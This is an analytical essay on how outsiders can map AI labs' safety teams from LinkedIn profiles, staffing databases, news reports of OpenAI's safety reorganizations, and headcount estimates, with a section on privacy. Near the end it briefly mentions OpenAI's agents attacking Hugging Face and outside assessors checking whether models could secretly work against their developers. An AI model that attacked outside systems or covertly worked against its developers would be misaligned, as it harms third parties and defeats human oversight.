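Most lab employees never give an interview or sign an open letter, but many have a LinkedIn profile, including engineers and managers who never publish a paper. The profiles share a standard format, so companies can collect millions of them and sell databases of who works where.

### What a profile records

A LinkedIn profile lists a person's present and past jobs, usually with the employer, title, location, and start and end dates, and sometimes with a description of the work. People enter this information themselves. Lightcast, a data vendor, warns customers in its note *Self-Reported Nature of Profile Data* that titles, dates and locations are only as accurate as the person's updates. Personal websites and social-media biographies have the same weakness and often lack dates.

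People also rewrite old entries. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, compared monthly versions of 29.4 million American LinkedIn profiles from August 2020 to January 2026. They found that 19.7% of users had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. In technology and information the share was nearly a third. The median edit came more than four years after the job had ended. Edits became more frequent in the six months before people changed employers, so many were probably rewriting their past for recruiters. (Two of the four authors work at Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the data.)

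These edits can mislead anyone who uses today's profiles to reconstruct an old team. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 2026 profiles overstate how common AI skills were in 2022 by around 30%. The edits aren't necessarily lies. The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories* points out that people may be adding details they had left out or describing old work in current vocabulary. Bloom and colleagues did not track words such as "alignment". But a researcher who called herself a "member of technical staff" in 2022 could easily have changed that to "alignment researcher" by 2026, and only a copy of her profile saved in 2022 would show the original title.

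### Why dates are more useful than titles

A title such as "member of technical staff" doesn't show which team a person is on. Dates are more useful because an outsider can combine them with other evidence. If a researcher has written three interpretability papers at Anthropic, and her profile lists a 2023 start date there and no end date, she probably still works there and may well be on the interpretability team. A start date could also have narrowed the four-month window in which Tomek Korbak moved from UK AISI to OpenAI.

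Reporters also use profiles to date departures. According to Gizmodo's *Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe "appears to have resigned" in April 2024 after more than four years on OpenAI's governance team. "Appears" is a sensible hedge because the date was self-reported on his LinkedIn profile.

End dates are less reliable than start dates. People like to share news of a new job, but someone who has just lost one may leave the old entry open for months. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) confirms that updates are especially slow after layoffs and other involuntary departures. Even a correct end date can mislead. According to Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025), Google DeepMind reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months and paid their salaries while they had no active work. These researchers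 could truthfully list DeepMind as their employer for up to a year after leaving their team.

### How Candela's move came to light

Moves within a company are harder to see because the employer stays the same. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024, when the company moved Aleksander Madry to other work without a public announcement. On 14 April 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI team working on healthcare uses of AI. Obsolete reported the change the next day.

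The public therefore learned of the move about three weeks after it happened, and only because Candela chose to post about it. Part of the change may have happened earlier. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently put all governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had been leading for two months. She would have started in mid-February, more than a month before Candela changed jobs.

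The spokesperson did not name a new head of Preparedness. Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judging which protections a model needed, while several teams shared the rest of the preparedness work. Candela would probably stay involved "in some capacity". The revised Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published on the day of the article, describes what the group does but does not name its leader.

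Candela's profile now listed him as "Former Head of Preparedness at OpenAI". The phrase is accurate, but a hurried reader could think he had left the company. A program that tracked only employers would have recorded no change. If he had also entered "intern" as his job title, he could have disappeared from some databases, because vendors often exclude interns.

The title of head of preparedness outlived this arrangement, since OpenAI gave it to Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026.

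### How companies turn profiles into databases

Revelio is a useful example because it has published its method in some detail. It first removes fake accounts, looking for signs such as missing dates, very frequent job changes and numbers in names. It also merges duplicate profiles of the same person. No filter for fake accounts is perfect. In an early test, *Identifying Fake Profiles in LinkedIn* (Adikari and Dutta, 2020) reported 87% accuracy with limited profile data.

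Next, Revelio matches employers, so that "BofA" and "Bank of America" count as one company. This is harder when a lab belongs to a larger firm. SignalFire, a venture capital firm with its own database, left Meta AI out of its analysis of AI labs in both the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) and the *State of Talent Report* (2026), because LinkedIn does not list the lab separately from Meta. SignalFire included Google DeepMind, but many teams elsewhere in Google share its Frontier Safety work, and their members may list Google as their employer.

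To classify jobs, Revelio drops words such as "senior" from the title and converts the rest into numbers that represent its meaning. It also converts the job description, the person's skills and career history, and descriptions written by colleagues with the same title. It then picks the closest match from a standard list of American occupations. If an interpretability researcher has entered only "member of technical staff", the program has to rely heavily on her earlier jobs and her colleagues' descriptions, and could easily class her as a software engineer. Revelio publishes the results in broad occupational groups, none of which is AI safety.

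Job changes also reach the database late. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used, the median gap between two visits to the same profile was 60 days, and any delay by the person in updating it adds to that. Revelio Labs uses past delays to predict moves not yet reported, so its figure for current staff is partly a forecast.

The last step corrects for people without profiles:

weight of each visible worker = 1 ÷ chance that such a worker appears in the data

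If engineers in California have a 90% chance of appearing in the data and nurses in Vermont have a 25% chance, each engineer who appears counts as about 1.1 workers and each nurse as 4.

Weighting profiles to account for missing employees works only if the people without profiles resemble those with them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 800 have profiles, so the database counts each profile as 1.25 people. If 40 of the people with profiles work on safety, the database would estimate 50. But if half of the lab's safety staff stay off LinkedIn for security reasons, the true number is 80.

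### Ten invented profiles

Many outsiders skip all this and search job titles for "safety" or "alignment". The ten people below all work at the same imaginary lab.

| Name | Title on profile | Actual work | AI safety? | Search finds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi | Research Scientist, Alignment | Trains models to admit mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Lena | AI Safety Engineer | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
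| Marco | Workplace Safety Manager | Runs fire drills | No | Yes |
| Nadia | Brand Alignment Lead | Keeps advertising consistent | No | Yes |
| Oskar | Scientist, Sequence Alignment | Compares DNA sequences | No | Yes |
| Priya | Member of Technical Staff | Interpretability | Yes | No |
| Quentin | Member of Technical Staff | Monitors AI agents | Yes | No |
| Rosa | Research Engineer | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No |
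| Samir | Member of Technical Staff | Speeds up model training | No | No |
| Tessa | Account Executive | Sells to banks | No | No |

The search finds five people, two of whom work on AI safety, so its precision is 40%. The lab has five safety staff in all, so recall is also 40%. The total is right only because the three wrong names offset the three missing ones, so checking it against a published headcount of five would not reveal the errors.

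Excluding "workplace", "brand" and "sequence" would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 40%. Adding "member of technical staff" to the search would find Priya and Quentin but wrongly include Samir. The wider search seems worthwhile with ten people, but it would perform much worse at a real lab. If 390 of a lab's 1,000 employees had the title and 40 of them worked on safety, it would add 350 wrong names to find 40 right ones.

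Profiles are better used to check where people work now, after other evidence has shown what they do. Priya's papers would show what she works on, and her profile would confirm that she is still at the lab. Quentin and Rosa would be harder to find unless they had published something or described their work on their profiles.

### How much of a workforce is visible

*GRAPH-EE* (Gray, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage by comparing staff counts from larger British companies' accounts with those from Diffbot, a commercial database of information from the public web. Diffbot's main source for these companies and their workers was profiles on professional networks.

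Diffbot's data covered 14% of the staff at the median company, and between 3% and 38% at the middle half of companies. Gray and colleagues also cite an earlier study of large American companies, based on a different vendor's data for 2016, in which median coverage was 26%. The vendor Revelio Labs says it covers about 65% of the American workforce, but its coverage of any particular company may differ.

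For about 7% of the British companies, Diffbot listed more workers than the company employed. Gray and colleagues suggest that it had probably confused companies with similar names, assigned overseas staff to the British parent, counted contractors and board members, or included some people twice. Data on a lab with many visiting fellows and contractors could have the same problem, so high coverage does not always mean the data are good.

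Coverage at AI labs is probably well above these medians. The British workers in Diffbot's data were younger than the overall workforce and much more likely to have degrees, which is also true of most lab researchers. But nobody has published a comparable test for a lab's safety teams, whose members may have more reason than most to avoid public attention.

Revelio Labs also compares its monthly changes in employment with the US government's survey of employers. It reports the correlation as 0.74 in one part of its methodology and 0.80 in another. Either figure is reassuring for someone studying the national economy, but errors that cancel out across 100 million people can still make an estimate for a team of 20 badly wrong.

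### A recent estimate of movement between labs

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. These are a vendor's figures, and Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on them.

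According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio of hires to departures at 22 to 1 for Anthropic and 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI.

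Comparing the labs needs care because DeepMind's latest figure is for a quarter that had not finished when Zeki compiled the data, while its rivals' figures cover the year before. Fast growth also raises the ratio of hires to departures, even if staff are no happier. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 1,000 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, though both lost the same share of their staff.

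The figures provide little information about safety teams in particular. Zeki groups research scientists and engineers with members of technical staff. It excludes managers and executives, so the data might not include the head of a safety team leaving for a rival.

Zeki's analysis of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is closer to what an outsider mapping a safety team would need. It started with the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper and found that 13 had since left the company. The same method would work for a safety paper, but it would not show who had changed teams within the company. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within a year, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as nuclear fusion.

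### Privacy

People publish profiles so that colleagues and recruiters can find them. They may not expect a stranger to combine a profile with papers, talks and social media posts into a list of who tests models for biological-weapons risks. Even if every entry was already public, such a list could help someone harass these people or pose as a recruiter to get secrets out of them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people even when they have made it public themselves. An organization that maps named staff needs a legal basis for doing so. This is often a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the interests of the people on the map do not override it. The organization should collect only what it needs, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when the work is done. It generally has to tell people that it holds their data, unless this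 would take disproportionate effort. People can also object. British law is similar, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. Journalism and research have some exemptions, but these vary by country.

Academic researchers often also go through an ethics review. Gray and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board and plan to release their data by company instead of by person. In *Linking survey and LinkedIn data*, researchers asked members of a British survey panel for consent before connecting their answers to their LinkedIn profiles. Getting consent from every employee of a lab would rarely be practical, but an outsider can at least correct or remove a person's entry on request.

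Most uses of a map of safety teams do not require the names of junior staff. An applicant wants to know what a team does and who leads it, and someone estimating the size of the field needs only totals. Policymakers may need the names of those who make or advise on release decisions. It is reasonable to name Candela, because he led a team with a public role and announced the change himself, but the people who worked for him can be counted without being named.

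Someone reconstructing a team's structure may still need names in a private file to match papers with profiles. Deleting the names before publication isn't always enough to prevent re-identification, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) lists among the risks of sharing data of this kind. For example, "an interpretability researcher in Zurich who joined from a university in March 2026" may fit only one person. Leaving out the city and month, or combining small teams into one total, would make that person much harder to find.

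## News reports and leaked memos about reorganizations

A reorganization is hard to detect from professional profiles because the people it affects keep the same employer and often the same title, so outsiders usually learn of it from a reporter. Journalists have described at least six changes to OpenAI's safety teams since 2023. Some of these journalists had read an internal memo, and others were rewriting another outlet's story.

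### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

In July 2023 Dave Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety. By December, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing his division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. OpenAI had already announced Superalignment in July.

Later coverage mentions two more units. Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which worked on policies for the company and for society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Joshua Achiam led Mission Alignment, which Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024.

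| Change | Took effect | Became public | First public source | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closed | Mid-May 2024 | By 17 May 2024 | Wired | Jan Leike, its leader: safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| AGI Readiness closed | Late October 2024 | 23 October 2024 | Brundage's own announcement | Brundage: other teams would absorb it |
| Mission Alignment closed | January or early February 2026 | By 11 February 2026 | Platformer | OpenAI: the members had moved to other roles |
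| Safety teams put under Mia Glaese | Early July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | Wired, from a staff memo | OpenAI: safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions |
| Preparedness closed (disputed) | End of July 2026 | By 16 August 2026 | Financial Times | OpenAI: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |

The comments on the two closures of 2024 come from leaders who were on their way out, so they are not the company's view.

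Some of the dates are approximate. Wired must have reported the end of Superalignment by the morning of 17 May 2024, because The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* places Leike's posts of that morning after Wired's report. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* dates the closure of Mission Alignment to February 2026, but that is when the news came out. Platformer reported only that the closure happened "in recent weeks", which could mean January.

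### Delays and lifetimes

Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness himself, so there was no delay before it became public. The closure of Superalignment and the July 2026 change seem to have become public within days. The Preparedness change took about 16 days, counting from 31 July, and the Mission Alignment change took some weeks.

Leadership changes within Preparedness became public after similar delays. Palazzolo reported Aleksander Madry's departure from the team in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* about a week after OpenAI told staff. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's exit took three weeks to become public.

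In the three of these seven cases with the shortest delays, a leader was leaving the company, while in the other four the leader stayed at the company in a different job. This makes sense, since people who resign often announce it, and people who change jobs within a company have less reason to. If the delays had nothing to do with departures, the chance that the three departures would have the three shortest delays would be 1 in 35. But several of the delays are rough guesses, and it is easy to find some pattern in seven cases after looking at them.

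The delays also cover only changes that became public, and there may be others that never did. OpenAI consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group in early 2025, but the change took about two months to become public, and the company described it only when Obsolete asked about Candela.

Lifetimes are harder to estimate. Superalignment lasted about 10 months and Mission Alignment about 16. Preparedness existed by December 2023, so if it closed in July 2026 it lasted at least 31 months. The average of the three is 19 months. (The starting date of AGI Readiness is unclear.)

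An average of closed teams makes teams look shorter-lived than they are, because it omits those that survive. Safety Systems was about 33 months old in September 2026 and still hiring. If every team has the same constant chance of closing each month, the standard estimate divides all the months that teams have existed by the number of closures:

(10 + 16 + 31 + 33) ÷ 3 = 30 months

OpenAI has closed only three safety teams, so the 95% confidence interval for a team's average lifespan runs from about one year to about twelve. An applicant who wants to know whether her new team will close within two years would get a probability somewhere between 15% and 85%, which is too wide a range to predict how long the team will last.

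### From quoted memo to rewritten story

The best-sourced of these reports is Zeff's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which Wired published on 10 July. Zeff had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, would replace him as interim head and report to Glaese.

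A memo like this is strong evidence of a reporting line, because employees learn from it who their managers are and a mistake would cause immediate confusion. It is weaker evidence of the company's reasons, since Chen wanted his staff to accept the change. Outsiders also see only the sentences the reporter chose to quote.

On-the-record statements come next, such as Chen's to Wired and those from the company's spokespeople. These people speak with authority but choose their words for the public, so it matters whether a statement helps the company. Confirmation of an awkward story is usually more credible than a denial, because a company has little reason to confirm a false story but may want to deny one that is partly true. For example, OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that the members of Mission Alignment had moved to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

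Readers can't check what an unnamed source was in a position to know, though the outlet's track record helps a little. Platformer did not name its source for the story about the closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, and the columnist disclosed having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic, a rival. OpenAI confirmed the closure, which removed most of the doubt about the closure itself.

Unnamed sources are less useful on morale. In August 2026 one described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" at OpenAI to the Financial Times, as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Another said that people saw the executive departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Both may have honestly reported what they heard from colleagues, but neither said how many people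 felt that way.

Rewritten stories rank last because they rarely contain evidence beyond the original. They are still useful when the original is behind a paywall, especially if they make it easy to find. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* attributes the news of Heidecke's departure to Wired and gives the date of Wired's report, so a reader knows what to look up.

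This ranking works for questions about names and reporting lines. But for a question such as whether a team gets the computing power it asks for, an unnamed researcher on the team may be a better source than a management memo.

### How rewriting adds errors

Two outlets mixed up Chen's memo to employees and his statement to Wired. Chen told Wired that it was important to integrate safety work with the development of new models, but TNW attributed this to the memo. He wrote in the memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", but Gizmodo reported that he said this to Wired. The mix-up matters because the admission about coordination is more credible when made to employees, who could see the problem for themselves.

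An error can also cause a reconstructed org chart to omit a position that still exists. The summary of Jackson Chen's Engadget article *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) describes an executive in charge of both research and safety as replacing Heidecke's role. But according to Zeff, the role continued under Jain, one level below that executive.

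News reports also tend to drop hedges. Gizmodo wrote that Mission Alignment "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment, while TNW called it Superalignment's successor. Even Gizmodo's hedged claim is doubtful, because Superalignment did technical research, while an OpenAI spokesperson described Mission Alignment as a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the community, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. A reader who took the two for successive versions of one team would think that OpenAI had closed its main alignment research effort twice.

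In August, TNW counted Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The list omits Mission Alignment, which TNW had included a month earlier, so the two articles give different totals. The August article does not explain the change, but the writer may have decided that a communications team did not belong on the list.

Calcalist's list omits Superalignment and names AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness, although Preparedness was at least nine months older than Mission Alignment. Calcalist also called Denise Dresser OpenAI's chief financial officer, but she was its chief revenue officer, as Axios and TNW reported. This mistake doesn't affect a map of safety teams, but it is a reason to check the article's other titles.

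The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* contradicts itself. It dates the post's creation to late 2025 but describes Scandinaro as replacing Madry, who left that post in mid-2024. It also omits Candela, who held the job in between.

A headline that gives only a person's role can fit more than one person. On 9 July, a day before Wired broke the news about Heidecke, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a top safety and policy executive would leave OpenAI on 24 July. The article could easily be about someone else, since Achiam told colleagues that week that he was leaving, and Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, also left in July. Anyone who assumed the headline referred to Heidecke may have given him someone else's departure date.

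The most consequential reporting mistake may be about OpenAI's unreleased model, Astra. TNW wrote in August that OpenAI had found that the model's hacking abilities had reached the critical threshold. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The company's Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at that level, so the wording affects whether readers think OpenAI was following its rule or taking a precaution.

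Automated summaries can spread published errors and overstatements. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the end of Preparedness as fact. It is dated 16 August, two days before OpenAI's denial. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view, but people who copy the sentence can easily leave out both warnings.

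Even careful outlets make mistakes, and these add up when each rewrites the last. If every rewrite has a 5% chance of changing a given fact, the chance that the fact has changed after three is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

### The Preparedness dispute

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed in public about whether Preparedness still existed, but they agreed on most of the details.

| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relayed it | OpenAI, 18 August 2026 |
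|---|---|---|
| Who works on biological risks and cybersecurity? | Senior staff in existing teams | Research leaders for these subjects |
| To whom do they report? | – | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
| Does the Preparedness team exist? | No, since the end of July | Yes |

The accounts are also consistent on AI self-improvement, the subject Scandinaro had reportedly moved to. OpenAI listed it among the subjects with research leaders but did not name the leaders. TNW concluded that the division of the work was not in dispute.

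The remaining question is what "team" means. If a team is any group whose name the company still uses, OpenAI may well be right. Its job list of 21 September still included a data scientist for Preparedness, though the ad could have been written before the change.

The newspaper's account is better supported if a team needs its own leader. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness to be "the directly responsible leader" for the whole subject, but it named no such person in its August statement. The lowest-level manager known to oversee all the subject leaders was Jain, who also ran the rest of Safety Systems.

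A team could also mean people who meet regularly and compare results across subjects, which is probably the most important sense for safety. Suppose a model can break into a laboratory's computers and explain the dangerous research it finds there. The cybersecurity leader might consider the model's knowledge of biology someone else's problem, and the biology leader might think the same about its hacking. TNW raised the concern that no single team now held "the whole picture". Neither account settles this, because there is no public evidence on whether the subject leaders meet.

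Obsolete reported that, in April 2025, several OpenAI teams already shared the preparedness work. By December, the company was again describing Preparedness as a small team and looking for someone to lead it. If dividing the work among teams counts as a closure, Preparedness first closed by April 2025, after about 16 months, and later reopened. Otherwise, the arrangement of August 2026 may not count as a closure either.

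OpenAI's other comments fit both accounts because they don't show whether a separate team remained. TNW reported that the company called the change streamlining. Calcalist quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

TNW corrected its story openly, putting OpenAI's denial at the top, admitting that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and leaving the original text underneath. But that text says that senior people "inside the teams shipping the product" now made the decisions about dangerous models, which goes beyond either account. The Verge's summary of the newspaper's story, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, mentions only existing teams, which could all be part of Safety Systems, and OpenAI said that the leaders reported to the head of safety.

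The newspaper had not withdrawn its story by 18 August. On the public evidence, OpenAI most likely stopped having a single dedicated leader for Preparedness but continued the work, perhaps under the same name.

### Saachi Jain's title and later changes

Jain was interim head of safety systems in the July memo, but OpenAI called her "our head of safety" in its August statement. The company may have made the appointment permanent in the five weeks between the two, or the spokesperson may have used a shorter title. TNW reported in July that OpenAI was searching for a permanent replacement for Heidecke, but no announcement has settled whether Jain got the job. A careful map would give her title as "interim head of safety systems, 10 July 2026" and add that OpenAI called her head of safety on 18 August.

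An outsider could have inferred Jain's role in Preparedness as early as 10 July, before OpenAI confirmed it. The company's ad for a head of Preparedness had placed the post in Safety Systems, and the memo put Jain in charge of that department.

David Robinson's resignation in late September briefly seemed to complicate this. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) calls him the safety head in its headline, but the text says he led the safety systems transparency team. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that he became leader of Safety Systems in 2024, but its list of the year's other departures names Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems. Zeff also reports that Heidecke took over the department in 2024.

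Robinson's work fits the narrower title. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He probably ran one team within Safety Systems, so Kommersant was probably also wrong to describe him as head of the safety department. His departure is therefore weak evidence of whether Jain was still in her post.

Other parts of the July map may have changed since. Axios cited a Wired report in August that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, but its leaders serve one-year terms, so she may no longer have been chair when she left in July 2026.

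### Lost independence or closer integration

Chen argued that putting safety under research would let safety staff influence models earlier. Tom's Guide explains that a team that first sees a model at the end of development can find problems, but by then the developers have made many of the choices that caused them. A researcher who sits with the developers could object while those choices are still easy to change.

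Critics cited by TNW argue that when its objection to a product fails, a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block the product than one that reports separately.

Both effects could occur together, with safety researchers fixing more problems during training but losing some of their ability to stop a launch. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often developers are willing to fix serious problems.

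The pace of work gives some support to each side. In his memo, Chen cited faster training and shorter release cycles as reasons for closer coordination. Robinson described much the same pressure in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International. Integration could help safety staff keep up with the pace, but it would not give them more time.

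The clearest evidence would be a record of what safety staff recommended before and after July 2026, who overruled them, and how often, but OpenAI does not publish one. A partial substitute would be the date on which safety staff first tested each model. A shift in those tests from the weeks before launch to the middle of training would support Chen's account of earlier involvement.

Pauses in development are weak evidence of a safety team's influence. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's rule that when a model reaches the critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, and by early October it had also held back a newer model and stopped training its most advanced ones, according to The News International. These decisions show that someone could stop the work, but they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked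 Hugging Face, when executives had their own reasons for caution regardless of what the safety staff advised.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that safety staff kept their influence and that they lost it. A pause after a public scandal might have an 80% chance if they kept it and 60% if they lost it, which would raise her confidence that they kept it only to 57%. A delay to a profitable launch, on safety staff's advice and with no scandal, might have chances of 30% and 5%. That would raise her confidence to 86%. (The percentages are invented.)

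TNW suggested instead watching whether OpenAI announces the next pause or someone else discovers it. This test would show how open the company is. It would be less useful for measuring the safety team's independence, because a company can promptly announce a pause that its chief executive ordered without consulting the team.

The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 may see some of the missing evidence. According to Zvi, Apollo Research's access includes records of interventions in training, which could show when someone stepped in. But Apollo's task is to check whether models could secretly work against their developers, so it has no particular reason to report on who won an argument between departments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages are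 one of the places where such an argument would be easiest to find.

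## Estimates of how many people work on safety

News reports about a reorganization usually name the managers involved but rarely give the size of their teams. Platformer's report that OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven people was an exception. Figures for a whole lab are estimates, and those for OpenAI since 2024 range from 15 people to about 200. Much of the difference comes from whom each estimate includes.

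### Olson's count of four labs

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March, compares what the labs say about safety with how they staff it. The labs declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find some. The Bloomberg version is paywalled, but the full text is available in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

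Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 working full time on this at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. The four labs had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so the share is

373 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 3.4%

or slightly less, depending on how far above 11,000 the total was.

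The broad definition of safety covered aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from harming users' mental health. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai also looked among members of technical staff, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug hunters don't work for the lab, so some of the 373 may not be employees. But Olson acknowledged that the search probably missed some relevant staff.

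The column does not explain how Glass.ai decided which people with the title "member of technical staff" worked on safety. Glass.ai can't have counted all of them, because about 39% of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn had that title in December 2025, and it found only 119 safety staff at Anthropic. The accuracy of the whole count depends heavily on how Glass.ai classified these people.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies know their own staff, and searches of public sources tend to miss people. But the objections are weak evidence of how low the estimates are, because a company would probably object to an unflattering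 number whether it was 10% or 70% too low.

The finding that a small minority of employees worked on safety is fairly robust to undercounting, although the 3.4% figure is not precise to a tenth of a percentage point. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, their share of the workforce would still be under 7%. For the share to reach 10%, the labs would need about 1,100 safety staff, and Glass.ai would have to have missed two out of three.

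Olson concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful. Her figures don't measure that directly. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as people who build models. If 3,000 of them built models (an invented figure), there would be about eight model builders for each safety worker. A headcount also leaves out computing power, which accounts for much of the labs' spending.

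A small team can also have a large effect. Olson points out that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude. She cites these as admired projects with few staff, but they are also reasons not to judge a lab's safety work by headcount alone.

Anthropic is the only lab whose own figure appears in the column. If the company grew steadily from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, it had about 3,100 in mid-March 2026, and 119 safety staff would be 3.8% of that total. The other three labs would have had 254 safety staff among roughly 7,900 employees, or 3.2%. On these rough numbers, Anthropic's share was only a little above the average of its rivals, though the share could differ widely between, say, OpenAI and xAI.

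Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, does give figures for those two labs: roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Neither figure is in Olson's text, and Mentat doesn't explain where they came from. They are possible, since subtracting 119, 200 and 3 from 373 leaves 51 for Google DeepMind, but almost any OpenAI figure below 250 would also leave a positive number. Mentat also calls the counting method undisclosed, although Olson described it, so whoever wrote the summary may not have read the whole column.

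### McAleese's estimate of the field

Labs employ only some of the people who work on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post dated 27 September 2025, McAleese (2025) tried to count the whole field, including universities, nonprofits and government bodies. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

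The technical total comes from a list of organizations with an estimated number of FTEs for each. The estimates add up to 629, or 604 without the organizations that had closed. McAleese put Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, a combined 85 FTEs, or 14% of the active total. His non-technical list has another 10 each for OpenAI and DeepMind. It has no entry for Anthropic, more likely because the list is incomplete than because the company had no policy staff.

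For a typical organization, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, the research it had produced, and the people associated with that research. He called the final number "an intuitive guess". For the large labs, he also judged how many full-time people their research agendas and published output implied. He included only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

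A reader commented that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed surprisingly small and asked how McAleese had arrived at them. He replied that he knew of only a few safety teams at each lab, but accepted that his figures might be too low because both companies had grown rapidly. He added that a weakness of the approach is that many people may work on safety only some of the time.

Another commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people by then, which would make McAleese's estimate of 30 at least a quarter too low. The commenter did not say where this figure came from, and the table still lists 30.

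McAleese corrected one error after a commenter noticed that the nonprofit Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The table now has a single row with 30. The total printed under the table is still 645, which is wrong because the rows add up to 629.

The most serious criticism concerned the estimates for earlier years. McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 post put it above 100. The commenter suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and so was still missing many. On that basis, the true figure could be 50% to 100% higher than his current total, or about 900 to 1,200.

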